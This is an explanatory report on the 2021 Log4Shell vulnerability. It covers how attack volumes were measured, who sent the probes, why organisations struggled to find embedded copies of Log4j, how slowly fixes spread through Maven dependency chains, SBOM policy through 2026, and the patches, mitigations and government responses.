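Nobody has a full count of the attacks that used Log4Shell. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that no authoritative source tracked exploitation across regions and industries, that many organisations collected no information on it, and that reporting was mostly voluntary. The published figures come from researchers and security companies, each of which could watch only a small part of the internet. These groups agree that probing began within hours of disclosure, but they report different volumes, largely because they counted different things.

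### How researchers count attacks

Attackers looking for vulnerable systems usually start by scanning. They often send probes to addresses without knowing what software runs there, so researchers can measure scanning by recording the probes they receive.

A network telescope is a range of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them, so any traffic that arrives is a scan, a side effect of an attack elsewhere or a mistake. A Log4Shell probe carries its lookup in a web request, which the sender transmits only after the server accepts a connection. Traditional telescopes never accept connections, so they record the attempt to connect but not its purpose. A reactive telescope accepts the connection, records what the sender transmits and then closes it.

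A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a real service so that attackers interact with it and reveal more of their methods. Singh and colleagues note that honeypots are harder to run in large numbers and that attackers can learn to recognise them. An address's history also affects what a honeypot records. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) found that addresses whose earlier services had appeared in search engines for internet-connected systems attracted seven times as many exploits as addresses with no such history.

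Telescopes miss attackers who choose their targets. Izhikevich and colleagues found that scanners interested in cloud services often avoid networks that host nothing real. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared three telescopes in April 2025 and identified 941,000 scanning addresses. Only 0.60% of these appeared in all three telescopes. Size explains part of the difference, since the largest telescope had more than 10 million addresses and the smallest, spread across five cloud companies, had 336. But the smallest also detected 6,800 scanners that the other two missed. A scanner choosing addresses at random would be very unlikely to reach several of those 336 and miss the 10 million.

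Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai carry traffic for many websites and filter out requests that look like attacks. Their logs record attempts against real sites, on a scale that researchers' network telescopes cannot match. However, the logs cover only the companies' customers and only requests the filters recognise, and they cannot show whether a blocked request would have succeeded. The companies also have a financial interest in the counts, because they sell protection against these attacks.

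None of these methods reliably separates attackers from researchers. A researcher can send the same kind of lookup as an attacker but direct it to a harmless server that only records which systems made contact. GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots to identify scanners, classified 78% of the scanning addresses it encountered in 2022 as "unknown", according to Izhikevich and colleagues.

### What four telescopes recorded

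Hiesgen and colleagues published the most detailed record of the first two months of attacks. They operated four reactive telescopes, one in the United States and three in the European Union, each with a block of 256 addresses. They counted an "event" whenever a sender transmitted a JNDI lookup, and used GreyNoise's data to classify most sources as malicious, benign or unknown. Data from the US telescope are missing from 28 December to 1 January.

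The first probe reached the US telescope at about 23:00 UTC on 9 December, eight and a half hours after exploit code appeared on Twitter and ten hours before Apache's announcement. It came from a source classed as malicious. The European telescopes recorded their first probes at about 15:00 the next day, from BinaryEdge, a company that scans the internet for information on security threats.

Activity peaked a little over a week after disclosure. On 18 December, the European telescopes recorded spikes of about 3,000 events. The US telescope recorded more than 40,000 a day on 19 and 20 December. One address in Russia sent 80% of them, about ten times as many as any other source at the time.

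Two days later, another address at the same Russian hosting company began a slower but longer scan. Over five days, the US telescope recorded more than 30,000 events a day, 76% of them from this address. Hiesgen writes in APNIC's *Log4Shell through the scope of a reactive network telescope* (2022) that the two addresses together produced about 60% of the traffic recorded in the US.

Both addresses sent probes designed to extract details such as a computer's name, operating system and Java version. No direct attempt to run code was seen from either. The first was classed as malicious, but Hiesgen and colleagues did not find enough evidence to class the second the same way. The largest spikes in the record may therefore have come from one or two operators gathering information about possible targets.

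The telescopes recorded 2,023 source addresses, of which 1,516 appeared only in the US, 123 only in Europe and 384 in both. The three European telescopes therefore missed three-quarters of the sources. Hiesgen and colleagues caution that it would take more telescopes to show whether attackers were concentrating on the US in general. In India, a reactive telescope run by Singh and colleagues recorded 48 scanning addresses on the first day of activity and was still receiving Log4Shell probes in 2025.

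By January the daily count had fallen to around 100 events in Europe and 2,000 or fewer in the US. Most benign scanners had stopped, while malicious ones continued. Some benign scans continued after the first week, although *The Log4j Incident* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, says they stopped within it. The paper's own data show that Alpha Strike, a security company whose scans it classes as benign, was behind most of a burst of probes on 18 December, and that Alpha Strike's network sent more in January.

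The researchers wanted benign scanners to keep measuring the number of vulnerable systems, since it changes as organisations install fixes. They suggested that the rapid decline in scanning might mean vulnerable services were becoming scarce. But attackers may also have finished their first search and turned to particular products. The telescopes were relatively quiet by 19 January, when the security company Sophos began to observe a wave of attacks cited by the Cyber Safety Review Board. The attacks targeted VMware Horizon servers, which give staff remote access to their desktops.

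### Who sent the probes

Criminals who already had a way to profit from hijacked computers were among the first to use Log4Shell. Hiesgen and colleagues report that within a day of the public release, security companies had seen two botnets, Mirai and Muhstik, using it to spread. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls, often to overwhelm websites with traffic. Other attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, which use a victim's computing power to earn money for the attacker.

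Hiesgen and colleagues tried to collect the malicious software in February 2022, but most of the servers named in the probes had already gone offline. Of the few samples they obtained, two were scripts for installing cryptocurrency miners. The sample is too small to show what most attackers wanted, but it is consistent with the companies' reports.

*Unraveling Log4Shell* (Doll, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft report that state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Turkey also used the flaw in December and January. Such groups may send only a few requests to chosen targets, so they could easily be missing from counts dominated by mass scanning.

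Akamai reported in December that about 57% of the attacks it had seen came from attackers already classed as malicious in its database. The Cyber Safety Review Board repeats the figure as a share of exploitation activity in the first week. But Akamai's *Threat Intelligence on Log4j CVE* applies it to the "attacking infrastructure", meaning the machines that sent the exploits. A single machine can send most of the traffic, as the Russian address did, so the 57% of machines known to Akamai could have sent much more or much less than 57% of the attacks.

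The remaining 43% could have included researchers, or experienced criminals using newly rented machines, as well as new attackers. One security company told the Board that known security vendors and researchers made a large number of the initial attempts. This is compatible with Akamai's figure, because the companies protected different networks and the mix of scanners changed during the first week.

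Counts by country are little help in identifying the attackers, because they are based on where a location database places each machine, not on who was using it. Recorded Future's *Log4Shell* found that nearly all the early scanning and exploitation it observed came through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses by relaying their traffic through other computers. Hosting companies, which rent out servers to customers anywhere, accounted for 79% of the traffic at Hiesgen and colleagues' US telescope and about a third at the European ones.

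### What 400 attempts per second means

The Board reports that Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second five days after disclosure. That is 24,000 a minute, close to the average of 24,642 blocked requests a minute that Graham-Cumming and Martinho give for 13 December in Cloudflare's own post.

Several other companies reported numbers in the millions:

- Akamai saw a sustained rate of about 2 million attempts an hour.
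- The security company Check Point had prevented 1.3 million attempts in total by 14 December, according to Korolov (2021), in *Enterprises See Exponential Growth in log4jshell Attacks*.
- Imperva's *Log4Shell log4j Remote Code Execution* reports almost 1.3 million attempts an hour within the first ten days, and more than 102 million blocked attempts in total.

Imperva's hourly figure is probably a peak, because an average of 1.3 million an hour would come to 312 million over ten days, three times the total the company reported for a longer period. Korolov also writes that Check Point saw attempts against "44% of all global networks". Check Point can observe only networks that use its products or share data with it, so the percentage presumably refers to those.

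The figure of 1.44 million attempts an hour is not a count of victims or targets. One sender can make many attempts. Cloudflare's *Actual CVE-2021-44228 payloads captured in the wild* reports that on 10 December blocked requests peaked at roughly 20,000 a minute, while only 200 to 400 addresses were scanning at any given time. If both figures describe the same minute, each address sent an average of 50 to 100 blocked requests in that minute.

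The same target could also receive many attempts. Imperva's *5 Things We've Learned About CVE-2021-44228* reports more than 20 million blocked attacks on 84,000 sites in about the first week, an average of roughly 240 per site. People scanning for the flaw tried different versions of a request and placed the lookup in different fields, because they did not know which fields a site would log.

Many targets could not have been vulnerable because they ran no Java software or had already installed the fix. The US network telescope, for example, received more than 40,000 events a day on addresses with no software to attack. Even on a vulnerable server, a probe might only have confirmed the flaw. Akamai found that the vast majority of the activity it observed was reconnaissance or testing.

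A filter's count of blocked requests also leaves out any attacks that got through. With the same 400 attempts per second, the number of victims could be very small or very large. Investigators have to determine that number from evidence on the victims' own systems, and confirmed break-ins were far fewer than the attempts.

Arithmetic errors can add to the confusion. Doll and colleagues state that Cloudflare blocked an average of 19,042.5 requests a minute from 10 to 13 December, "totaling 27,421,200 blocks over the four-day period". The average is correct, but multiplying it by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives 27,421,200, so the total covers only one average day. Cloudflare's daily figures give about four times as many:

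| Date | Mean blocked requests per minute | Total for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | 5,483 | 7.9 million |
| 11 December | 18,606 | 26.8 million |
| 12 December | 27,439 | 39.5 million |
| 13 December | 24,642 | 35.5 million |
| All four days | 19,042.5 | 109.7 million |

The calculation assumes that each mean applies to a full day. If Cloudflare's filters were active for only part of 10 December, the total would be slightly lower.

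The companies' figures do not give a single date for the peak either. Of the four days for which Cloudflare published a daily average, 12 December had the highest. GreyNoise's *Exploit activity for Apache Log4j vulnerability* (2021) reported that the number of addresses scanning for the flaw was falling by 15 December, but Imperva saw attempts peak on 23 December. These findings can all be correct because GreyNoise counted scanners, whereas Cloudflare and Imperva counted requests. Requests can rise while the number of scanners falls if a few scanners become much more active, as happened at the US telescope in the second half of December.

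### How quickly the attacks spread

The timing is fairly clear, although the volumes are hard to compare. Cloudflare recorded an attempt nine minutes after the post on Twitter. A technology services company told the Board that it saw a spike in scanning less than two hours after the flaw was published, though the report does not specify which publication this refers to. Other scanners reached the US telescope that evening, and botnets were using the flaw within about a day.

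The telescope data suggest that attackers tried known websites before they searched the internet as a whole. Kempen and colleagues use 100,000 probes a second as an example scanning speed. At that rate, a scanner could probe all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, in about 12 hours. If it chose addresses at random, it would reach a block of 256 addresses about once every three minutes. Even at a hundredth of that speed, it would reach the block in less than five hours on average.

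Yet the US telescope recorded nothing for eight and a half hours after the post, and the European ones recorded nothing for a full day. Fast, random scans of the entire internet probably did not begin in the first few hours, then. But the telescopes would have missed any scanners that deliberately avoided them, and the US block was part of a telescope well known to researchers. The first attempt Cloudflare recorded after disclosure was against a gaming website.

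In APNIC's article, Hiesgen suggests that ready-made tools may explain why attacks increased so quickly. Hiesgen and colleagues found free software online for running the server side of a JNDI attack, in which the attacker's computer answers the victim's lookup. They confirmed that servers used in real attacks behaved like this software, and found 183 malicious servers by searching the internet for similar behaviour. The software was older than Log4Shell, and the technique had been public since the Black Hat presentation in 2016.

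Mass probing began within hours, with ordinary scanning programs and existing attack tools that needed no AI. AI could have done little to shorten the nine minutes between the release of the exploit code and the first attempt to use it. It might have saved attackers more time before 9 December, by helping them work out an exploit from the public fix.

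## Finding every copy of Log4j

Attackers could probe every address with little effort, so they did not need to know which systems contained Log4j. Defenders had to find each copy before they could fix it, and one missed copy could let an attacker in. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that security teams often could not tell where the vulnerable code was in their own systems.

### Why organisations could not tell whether they were affected

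One of the clinics from the earlier example had bought appointment software with a search component that contained Log4j. On 10 December 2021, its IT manager read the news and asked the software company whether the product was affected.

The company's programmers don't find Log4j in their own code or in the list of components they chose, because it is a transitive dependency, meaning that one of those components brings it in. To find it, they have to make their build tool print the full dependency tree. They have to do this for every version that customers still run, because older versions may contain different components.

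The IT manager could search the clinic's server in the meantime, but the search might miss Log4j because of how Java programs are packaged. Java code usually comes in archives, compressed files that hold many smaller ones. Developers often put the archives of all the libraries they use inside one larger archive, so that customers have a single file to install. Log4j can therefore be several archives deep, where a search for file names will not find it. Some developers unpack a library and merge its code into their own, which leaves no separate Log4j file to find.

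Ordinary vulnerability scanners also had trouble finding Log4j. Many of them compare the programs installed on a computer with a list of known flaws, but Log4j is usually embedded in another program. The Board named this embedding as one reason for the difficulty.

To learn whether a product it bought contains Log4j, the clinic depends on the supplier, which may be waiting for answers from its own suppliers. The Board found that many organisations relied on their suppliers in this way. Some remained worried even after suppliers reported updating their products, because applications and components depend on one another.

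Finally, the clinic has to know which products it owns. A supplier's warning doesn't help with a server that a former employee set up and nobody recorded. Large organisations had the same problem. The Board reported in 2022 that the US government had no central inventory of the software its agencies used. It found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but that few could respond this way. Experts told the Board that cataloguing software down to its components could take a prohibitive amount of labour, and the Board concluded that the tools to automate this at scale did not exist.

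### What each way of searching finds and misses

Organisations searched for Log4j with whatever tools they had. The Board lists scanning tools, security software that monitors individual computers, and scripts that vendors supplied or staff wrote. Organisations with penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, also had them probe selected systems by hand.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
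|---|---|---|
| Searching files | Copies on computers the organisation controls, including copies nobody recorded | Copies inside archives the tool does not open, code merged into another program, and sealed devices that allow no search |
| Reading dependency lists | Direct and transitive dependencies of software the organisation builds itself | Bought products, code that someone copied by hand, and old versions for which nobody kept a list |
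| Scanning over the network | Systems that react to a harmless test, whatever their files are called | Systems the scanner cannot reach, and those that do not log the part of the request that carried the test |
| Asking suppliers | Products whose contents only the supplier knows | Products missing from the inventory, and suppliers that do not know or do not answer |

A network scan comes closest to testing what an attacker could do, but a negative result is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a firewall stops the system from contacting the tester's server, the result is negative even when the vulnerable code is there. A positive result can be hard to trace, because a web server may pass its logs to another machine that has the vulnerable copy.

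File searches, by contrast, can find copies that no outsider could reach, such as one in an old installation folder that no program uses. An organisation with thousands of results then has to work out which ones matter most. Combining the methods helps with this. Israel's National Cyber Directorate told the Board that it had used scanners inside and at the edge of networks together with a comprehensive database of equipment and data from internet providers.

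### The public list of affected products

Without shared information, every customer would have had to ask every supplier whether its products were affected. On 13 December 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, opened a public list of affected products and recommended remedies on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to the Board, the researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre gave critical help in setting it up. Vendors and many other researchers then helped extend it.

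The list saved work for customers and suppliers, and the Board described it as well received. But it covered only products that someone had checked. A product might be missing because it was safe, because its maker had not finished checking it, or because nobody had thought to submit it. Customers also had to match the list against their own inventories, so it was least useful to those with the worst records.

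### How many Java packages were affected

Google's *Open Source Insights* service, which Cybersecurity Dive described as experimental, maps dependencies between open source packages. Google (2021) used it to survey Maven Central and found that, as of 16 December, 35,863 packages, over 8% of the repository, had at least one version that depended on the affected code.

Three days later, Google cut the estimate to just over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. The first count covered two parts of Log4j because the official CVE entry had listed both: log4j-core, which does the logging, and log4j-api, the interface programmers use to call it. The entry later made clear that only log4j-core had the flaw, so Google removed the packages that used only log4j-api. Both figures still circulate, but the lower one is correct.

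Google first reported that 4,620 packages, about 13%, had a fixed version, and then raised the share to 25% in its revised count. But 25% of the revised total of 17,000 is only about 4,250 packages, so the increase came more from the smaller total than from three days of repairs.

Even 4% was high for Maven Central, where the average security advisory affected 2% of packages and the median less than 0.1%, according to Google. Like Sonatype's count, both estimates leave out commercial products. They also don't show how many packages an attacker could exploit, since a package can depend on Log4j without logging text from outsiders.

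Most of the packages did not use Log4j directly. In the first count, about 7,000 did. For more than 80% of the packages, the affected code was at least two levels down the dependency chain. Google reported that it was five levels down in a majority of packages and nine levels down in some. Google published these depths before revising its count, so they include packages that used only log4j-api.

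Log4j was an extreme case of a common pattern, in which software inherits a vulnerability from a dependency of one of its dependencies. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4.1 million releases. Only 1% had a known vulnerability of their own, but 46.8% had at least one through a transitive dependency. Across the whole repository, packages with a vulnerability had an average of about 18,000 releases that depended on them directly and 143,000 that depended on them through one other package. Many of these inherited vulnerabilities would do no harm, because the dependent program never runs the faulty code.

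### How quickly projects updated

Projects that used Log4j directly and were under active development often responded quickly. In *Drop it All or Pick it Up?*, Maeprasart, Ouni and Kula (2024) started with 367 Maven projects that depended on log4j-core, 227 of which had their code on GitHub. In activity from 1 to 27 December 2021, they found 53 projects that had discussed Log4j or proposed related changes. These projects had 219 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 354 issues (reports or questions).

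The median time from disclosure to a pull request was 4.9 days. Developers then took a median of half a day to deal with the pull request, and the whole process took about six days. The slowest took 14 days. The data end 17 days after disclosure, so these figures exclude projects that took longer or never responded.

Maeprasart and colleagues found that developers dealt with all kinds of pull requests faster after the disclosure, rather than dropping everything else to fix Log4j. Pull requests about Log4j stayed open longer than the others even though they were smaller, typically changing a single file. One reason may be that developers needed to exchange information. Half of the 208 comments that the researchers classified gave or asked for information, and one comment asked when a fix would reach Maven.

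*Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,650 packages that used log4j-core directly and found that 2,210 had moved from an earlier version to 2.17.0 or later. Apache released 2.17.0 about a week after the first fix, to correct another flaw that could crash a program. Of the packages that moved, 72.67% did so within three months and 95.07% within a year.

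The sample includes only packages that updated, so these percentages do not mean that 95% of affected packages were safe within a year. Tanaka and colleagues describe the remaining 4.93% as packages that were very late or failed to respond, but even these had to update to enter the sample. The other 8,440 packages include some that nobody maintained any longer and some that had never used an old version.

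The study can also overstate how long maintainers took to fix Log4Shell. A package that moved to version 2.16.0 in mid-December and to 2.17.0 in March would count as taking three months, although it had been free of Log4Shell since December. Apache fixed the flaw in 2.15.0, but Tanaka and colleagues write that 2.16.0 still contained it.

The median delay was 10 days for packages that adopted the fix in a patch release, the smallest kind of update, and 109 days for those that adopted it in a major release, which may break compatibility with earlier versions. Packages that released new versions often also tended to respond sooner, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. A team that publishes only once a year has to prepare a special release for a fix or make its users wait.

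Log4Shell received far more attention than most flaws. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, studied 3,362 vulnerabilities and how long direct dependents took to adopt the fixes:

- In 46,536 cases a fix existed before the flaw became public and the dependent adopted it afterwards. The median delay was 151 days.
- In 3,313 cases the flaw became public before there was a fix. The median was 249 days.
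- In another 24,144 cases the dependent had adopted the fix before the flaw became public.

The delay of 151 days may be too low, because Yang-Smith and Abdellatif measured it from the first fixed release to the dependent's last vulnerable release, which came before its first safe one. (Their abstract also uses the figure of 151 days for the average time that maintainers took to fix low-severity flaws after disclosure.) The studies used different methods, so the gap between six days and 151 is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the publicity around Log4Shell made maintainers act much faster than usual, and that the fix for a less famous flaw would spread more slowly.

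### How delays add up along a chain

All three studies of update times looked at packages individually. Most affected packages depended on Log4j indirectly, through a chain of other packages, where each maintainer may have to wait for the previous one to update.

The cause is how Java projects specify their dependencies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, found that 99% of dependency specifications on Maven name a single preferred version. If a project asks for version 3.1 of a search component and the component's makers release 3.2 with the fix, the project keeps getting 3.1, with the old Log4j, until somebody changes the number and publishes a new release of the project. In some other systems, such as npm for JavaScript, projects commonly accept a range of versions and pick up a fix the next time they build.

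Suppose the appointment software is five levels from Log4j. An error reporter uses Log4j, a search engine uses the error reporter, a search component uses the search engine, a web toolkit uses the search component, and the appointment software uses the toolkit. Each maintainer waits for the previous one to release a fixed version. The middle column of the table assumes that each takes six days, about the median for the quick responders of December 2021. In the last column, the web toolkit's maintainers include the fix in a major release and take 109 days.

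| New release | Days since Apache's fix if everyone takes 6 days | Days since Apache's fix if the toolkit takes 109 days |
|---|---|---|
| Error reporter | 6 | 6 |
| Search engine | 12 | 12 |
| Search component | 18 | 18 |
| Web toolkit | 24 | 127 |
| Appointment software | 30 | 133 |

With five prompt maintainers, the clinics would get a fixed product on 9 January 2022, a month after Apache's release. One slow maintainer would delay this to 22 April. The company that makes the appointment software would take six days in both cases, so its promptness would not prevent the delay. If every maintainer took the 151 days that Yang-Smith and Abdellatif found to be typical, the fix would take just over two years to reach the clinics, which would then still have to install it.

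Real chains are less orderly, because some maintainers prepare their updates while they wait and others do not notice that they need one. Apache also released further corrected versions during December, so a careful maintainer might have had to update again before the first fix reached the end of the chain.

The appointment company could take a shortcut by specifying a corrected version of Log4j itself. Maven normally uses the version of a library nearest the top of the dependency tree, so this would override the old version five levels down. The company would first have to know that Log4j was there, and then test whether the components in between worked with the new version. Zhang and colleagues found override settings in only 6.5% of the project files they examined. These settings do not pass to other projects that use the software, so each of those would need its own.

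Until 1 April 2023, Zhang and colleagues tracked the libraries on Maven Central that depended, directly or indirectly, on a vulnerable version of log4j-core. The share whose latest version was still affected fell to 65% in three months, but took 308 days to reach 50%. It fell fastest among direct dependents and more slowly at each further level of dependency. Developers were still publishing new versions with the vulnerable code 15 months after disclosure, and 94% of the affected versions published since disclosure contained it only indirectly.

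This figure differs from the 95% within a year that Tanaka and colleagues reported because the two studies counted different packages. Tanaka and colleagues counted only direct dependents that had updated, whereas Zhang and colleagues also included indirect dependents and packages that never updated. Zhang and colleagues' figure is the better guide to how much of the repository remained vulnerable.

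Zhang and colleagues also examined 9,220 Java projects on GitHub that had at least 20 stars, a sign of popularity. Of the 973 that used log4j-core, 392 still had a vulnerable version in April 2023. These were mostly programs that no other Maven package depended on, so the old versions remained in applications as well as in archived libraries.

Some maintainers delay fixes in many other packages. Across all the Java vulnerabilities in the study, direct dependents of the faulty library were responsible for 35% of the blocked or affected paths, and all the intermediate levels below them together for 37%. It therefore makes sense to start with the most widely used packages near the faulty library. In December 2021 Google published a list of 500 affected packages with some of the highest indirect use, so that volunteers could help where a fix would unblock the most other packages.

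A more ambitious remedy is to let projects accept a range of versions. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, Ranger, that works out which newer versions are safe and compatible. In their simulation, if maintainers had adopted its suggestions after Log4Shell, this would have fixed 90% of the 11,822 vulnerable library versions published since the disclosure. Maintainers would have to trust the tool, though, and automatic updates would spread a faulty or malicious new version as quickly as a fix.

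### Component lists in 2021

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In principle, if every supplier had provided one, the clinic's IT manager could have searched them all for Log4j within minutes, without opening archives or waiting for suppliers to reply.

The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to representatives of organisations that were already using software bills of materials (SBOMs), and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j in December 2021. The Board said this was because some lists lacked the versions of the components, and suppliers described the same fields in different ways, which made it hard for customers to process the lists automatically.

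If a software list includes Log4j without its version number, the clinic can't tell from the list whether it has the flaw or the fix. The same component can also be listed under different names, so a search for one name misses the others.

SBOMs were also new. President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity had set out steps towards their use by federal suppliers in May 2021, and the US government first described what they should contain that July, five months before Log4Shell. The Board's finding therefore shows that early SBOMs did not help, but it is weak evidence about what mature ones could do. The Board called them promising and recommended that developers ship them with their software, and that the White House budget office set clear expectations and a timetable for federal suppliers.

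### Component lists since 2021

The US government used to require agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producers of certain software, a signed statement about how they had developed it. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that the budget office withdrew this requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

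Under the new policy, each agency decides what assurance it needs. It may, but need not, require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. Vought kept the requirement that agencies maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware. That is a sensible priority, since an SBOM is of little use to an agency that does not know where it runs the product. But an inventory that lists only product names would not have revealed Log4j.

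Technical guidance has meanwhile become more detailed. CISA published a draft update of the 2021 baseline in August 2025 and released the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner organisations from the United States and abroad. It raises the number of minimum data fields from seven to 17, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

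CISA's revised guidance changes what suppliers should record about a component's version and identity, which bears on the problems of 2021. Suppliers should now also give a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which lets a customer recognise an identical file under another name. They should also state when they do not know something. The guidance creates no new legal duty and, as TechInformed points out in its title, contains no test for components that a supplier has left out, so a customer who finds no Log4j in an SBOM still has to trust that the list is complete.

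The European Union will require SBOMs by law. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, six years after Log4Shell. From then, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common, machine-readable format that covers "at least the top-level dependencies", according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

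That minimum would have missed many copies of Log4j, which was below the top level in more than 80% of the packages in Google's first count. An SBOM for the appointment software could list only the web toolkit and still comply. The act also does not require manufacturers to give customers the SBOM, which is part of a product's technical documentation. A full list would still help a manufacturer answer customers' questions quickly.

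Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in their products, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a 24-hour deadline for these reports. In another emergency like Log4Shell, the reports could show authorities early on which products attackers were exploiting. But a manufacturer first has to find out that its product contains the faulty library, and the SBOM duty that would help with this begins 15 months after the reporting duty.

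Evidence that SBOMs now shorten the search is mostly indirect. CISA writes that tools have advanced far beyond those of 2021 and that organisations can match SBOM data with security advisories. Its introduction cites wider adoption as support, but no timed searches. Wider adoption means that more organisations have SBOMs, which they largely lacked in 2021. To show that SBOMs save time, researchers would have to measure how long organisations with and without them take to find the same component, and how many copies each group misses.

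## Patching under pressure, and how far it got by 2026

Organisations that had found their copies of Log4j then had to replace them more than once in December 2021. Apache issued four corrected versions in less than three weeks, because the publicity around Log4Shell led researchers to examine the library closely and report further flaws.

### Four releases in December 2021

| Release | Flaw it corrected | Date the flaw became public | Severity score |
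|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Log4Shell | 9 and 10 December | 10.0 |
| 2.16.0 | The fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete, so outsiders could still run code on systems with certain non-default settings | 14 December | 9.0 |
| 2.17.0 | With certain non-default settings, an outsider's text could send Log4j into an endless loop and crash the program | 18 December | 5.9 |
| 2.17.1 | An attacker who could already change Log4j's configuration could use it to run code | 28 December | 6.6 |

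The dates come from the Cyber Safety Review Board and the scores from Apache Logging Services. The current Apache page lists 2.17.0 as the fix for the last flaw, but the Board and an older Apache Log4j security page both list 2.17.1. Organisations still running Java 6 or 7 had to follow separately numbered series of releases.

Apache came to see the flaw that prompted 2.16.0 as more serious than it first had. *Apache Log4j CVEs*, the Apache Software Foundation post that announced the release on 13 December, warned only that an attacker could cause a denial of service. Apache's current security page says that the flaw can leak information and allow remote code execution in some environments, and that researchers demonstrated this on macOS and three versions of Linux. An organisation that had postponed 2.16.0 because it seemed to prevent only crashes would have had to change its plans.

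Each release meant repeating most of the work. The company that makes the clinics' appointment software had to build a new version, test it and send it out, and each clinic then had to find a time to stop the system and install the update. A clinic that had installed the update with 2.15.0 by 13 December was already out of date. The Board found that the additional flaws contributed to confusion and "patching fatigue". Organisations had to work out which version they needed while new notices arrived from Apache, suppliers, governments and the press.

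Most systems did not need all four upgrades urgently. Only 2.15.0 corrected a flaw that affected Log4j's default settings, and attackers could use the flaw fixed in 2.17.1 only if they could already change the configuration. An organisation that knew its own settings could have installed 2.15.0 immediately and scheduled some of the later releases for January. But customers often could not see how a supplier had configured Log4j inside a product, so it was safer for them to install every release, even though many of the upgrades were probably unnecessary.

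Apache had released 2.15.0 earlier than planned because the details leaked, which may help to explain why the fix was incomplete. But Log4j's maintainers have also released incomplete fixes without such pressure. Version 2.25.3 was supposed to fix the flaw that Samuli Leinonen reported in 2025, in which Log4j failed to check the identity of the computer receiving its logs. The fix worked for one of the two settings that control the check, and the maintainers corrected the other in 2.25.4. That version only partly fixed another flaw, which produced malformed log records, and 2.25.5 and 2.26.1 completed the repair. These flaws were of medium severity, so the extra releases caused no emergency.

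### Protecting systems that could not be upgraded

Many security engineers told the Board that upgrading immediately was complex or impossible, especially when a supplier had not yet released a patch. They used mitigations, which reduce the risk without an upgrade. Most of these blocked one step of the attack. Filters were meant to stop the attacker's text before it reached Log4j, removing the lookup component kept Log4j from passing the text to JNDI, and blocking outgoing connections kept JNDI from reaching the attacker's computer.

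| Mitigation | Cost | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming web requests | Staff had to keep the rules up to date and check that they did not block legitimate visitors | Filters missed requests they did not recognise and text that arrived by other routes |
| Removing the JNDI lookup component from Log4j | Staff had to find and alter every copy, and usually restart the program | Reinstalling the product could bring the component back |
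| Changing the faulty code while the program was running | Staff had to alter a live system, with some risk of crashing it | The change could disappear when the program restarted |
| Restricting outgoing connections | Staff had to work out which connections each server needed | Any connection that remained open might still be usable, and the faulty code stayed in place |
| Disconnecting the system | The organisation lost the service | It could last only as long as the organisation could manage without the system |

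Filtering was the quickest option for an organisation with many websites, because one rule could cover them all, but it was also the least reliable. The Board reports that within days people on social media were sharing variants of the attack and ways to disguise it, so the filters needed repeated updates. Removing the component was more reliable but required the same search for hidden copies as an upgrade.

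Singh and colleagues also list configuration changes that prevented lookups. Turning off lookups in messages blocked Log4Shell's usual route, but not the flaw that version 2.16.0 fixed. With that flaw, the attacker's text reached Log4j through extra details that the configuration added to each log entry. The Board noted that later guidance superseded some early mitigations, and organisations that had relied on them had to do more work.

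The mitigations were still worth using because they could protect a system during the first days, when attacks were increasing rapidly and many suppliers had no update to offer. Their main danger came later, when a system with only a temporary fix could be marked as done while it still contained the vulnerable code.

### Government orders and guidance

On 10 December CISA added Log4Shell to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which it had started five weeks earlier. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers are using and that US federal agencies have to fix. On 17 December CISA issued Emergency Directive 22-02, which required civilian executive-branch agencies to address the Log4j vulnerabilities within two weeks. The directive set out mitigations for vulnerable products and advice on what to patch first.

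The two-week deadline was short for organisations that had no central inventory of their software. The requirements also changed while the agencies were working, because the flaw fixed in 2.17.0 became public the day after the directive and the one fixed in 2.17.1 ten days after that. The directive did not apply to private companies, state governments or the armed forces. CISA could only advise companies, and on 22 December it published joint guidance with the FBI, the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

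The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could put more pressure on companies. On 4 January 2022 it warned that it intended to use its "full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j or similar flaws. According to the Board, anecdotal reports suggest the warning prompted significant work at companies worried about enforcement. That evidence is thin, and it came from CISA rather than from the companies. The Board still recommended this approach for the future, with CISA supplying the technical advice and regulators using their powers to make companies follow it.

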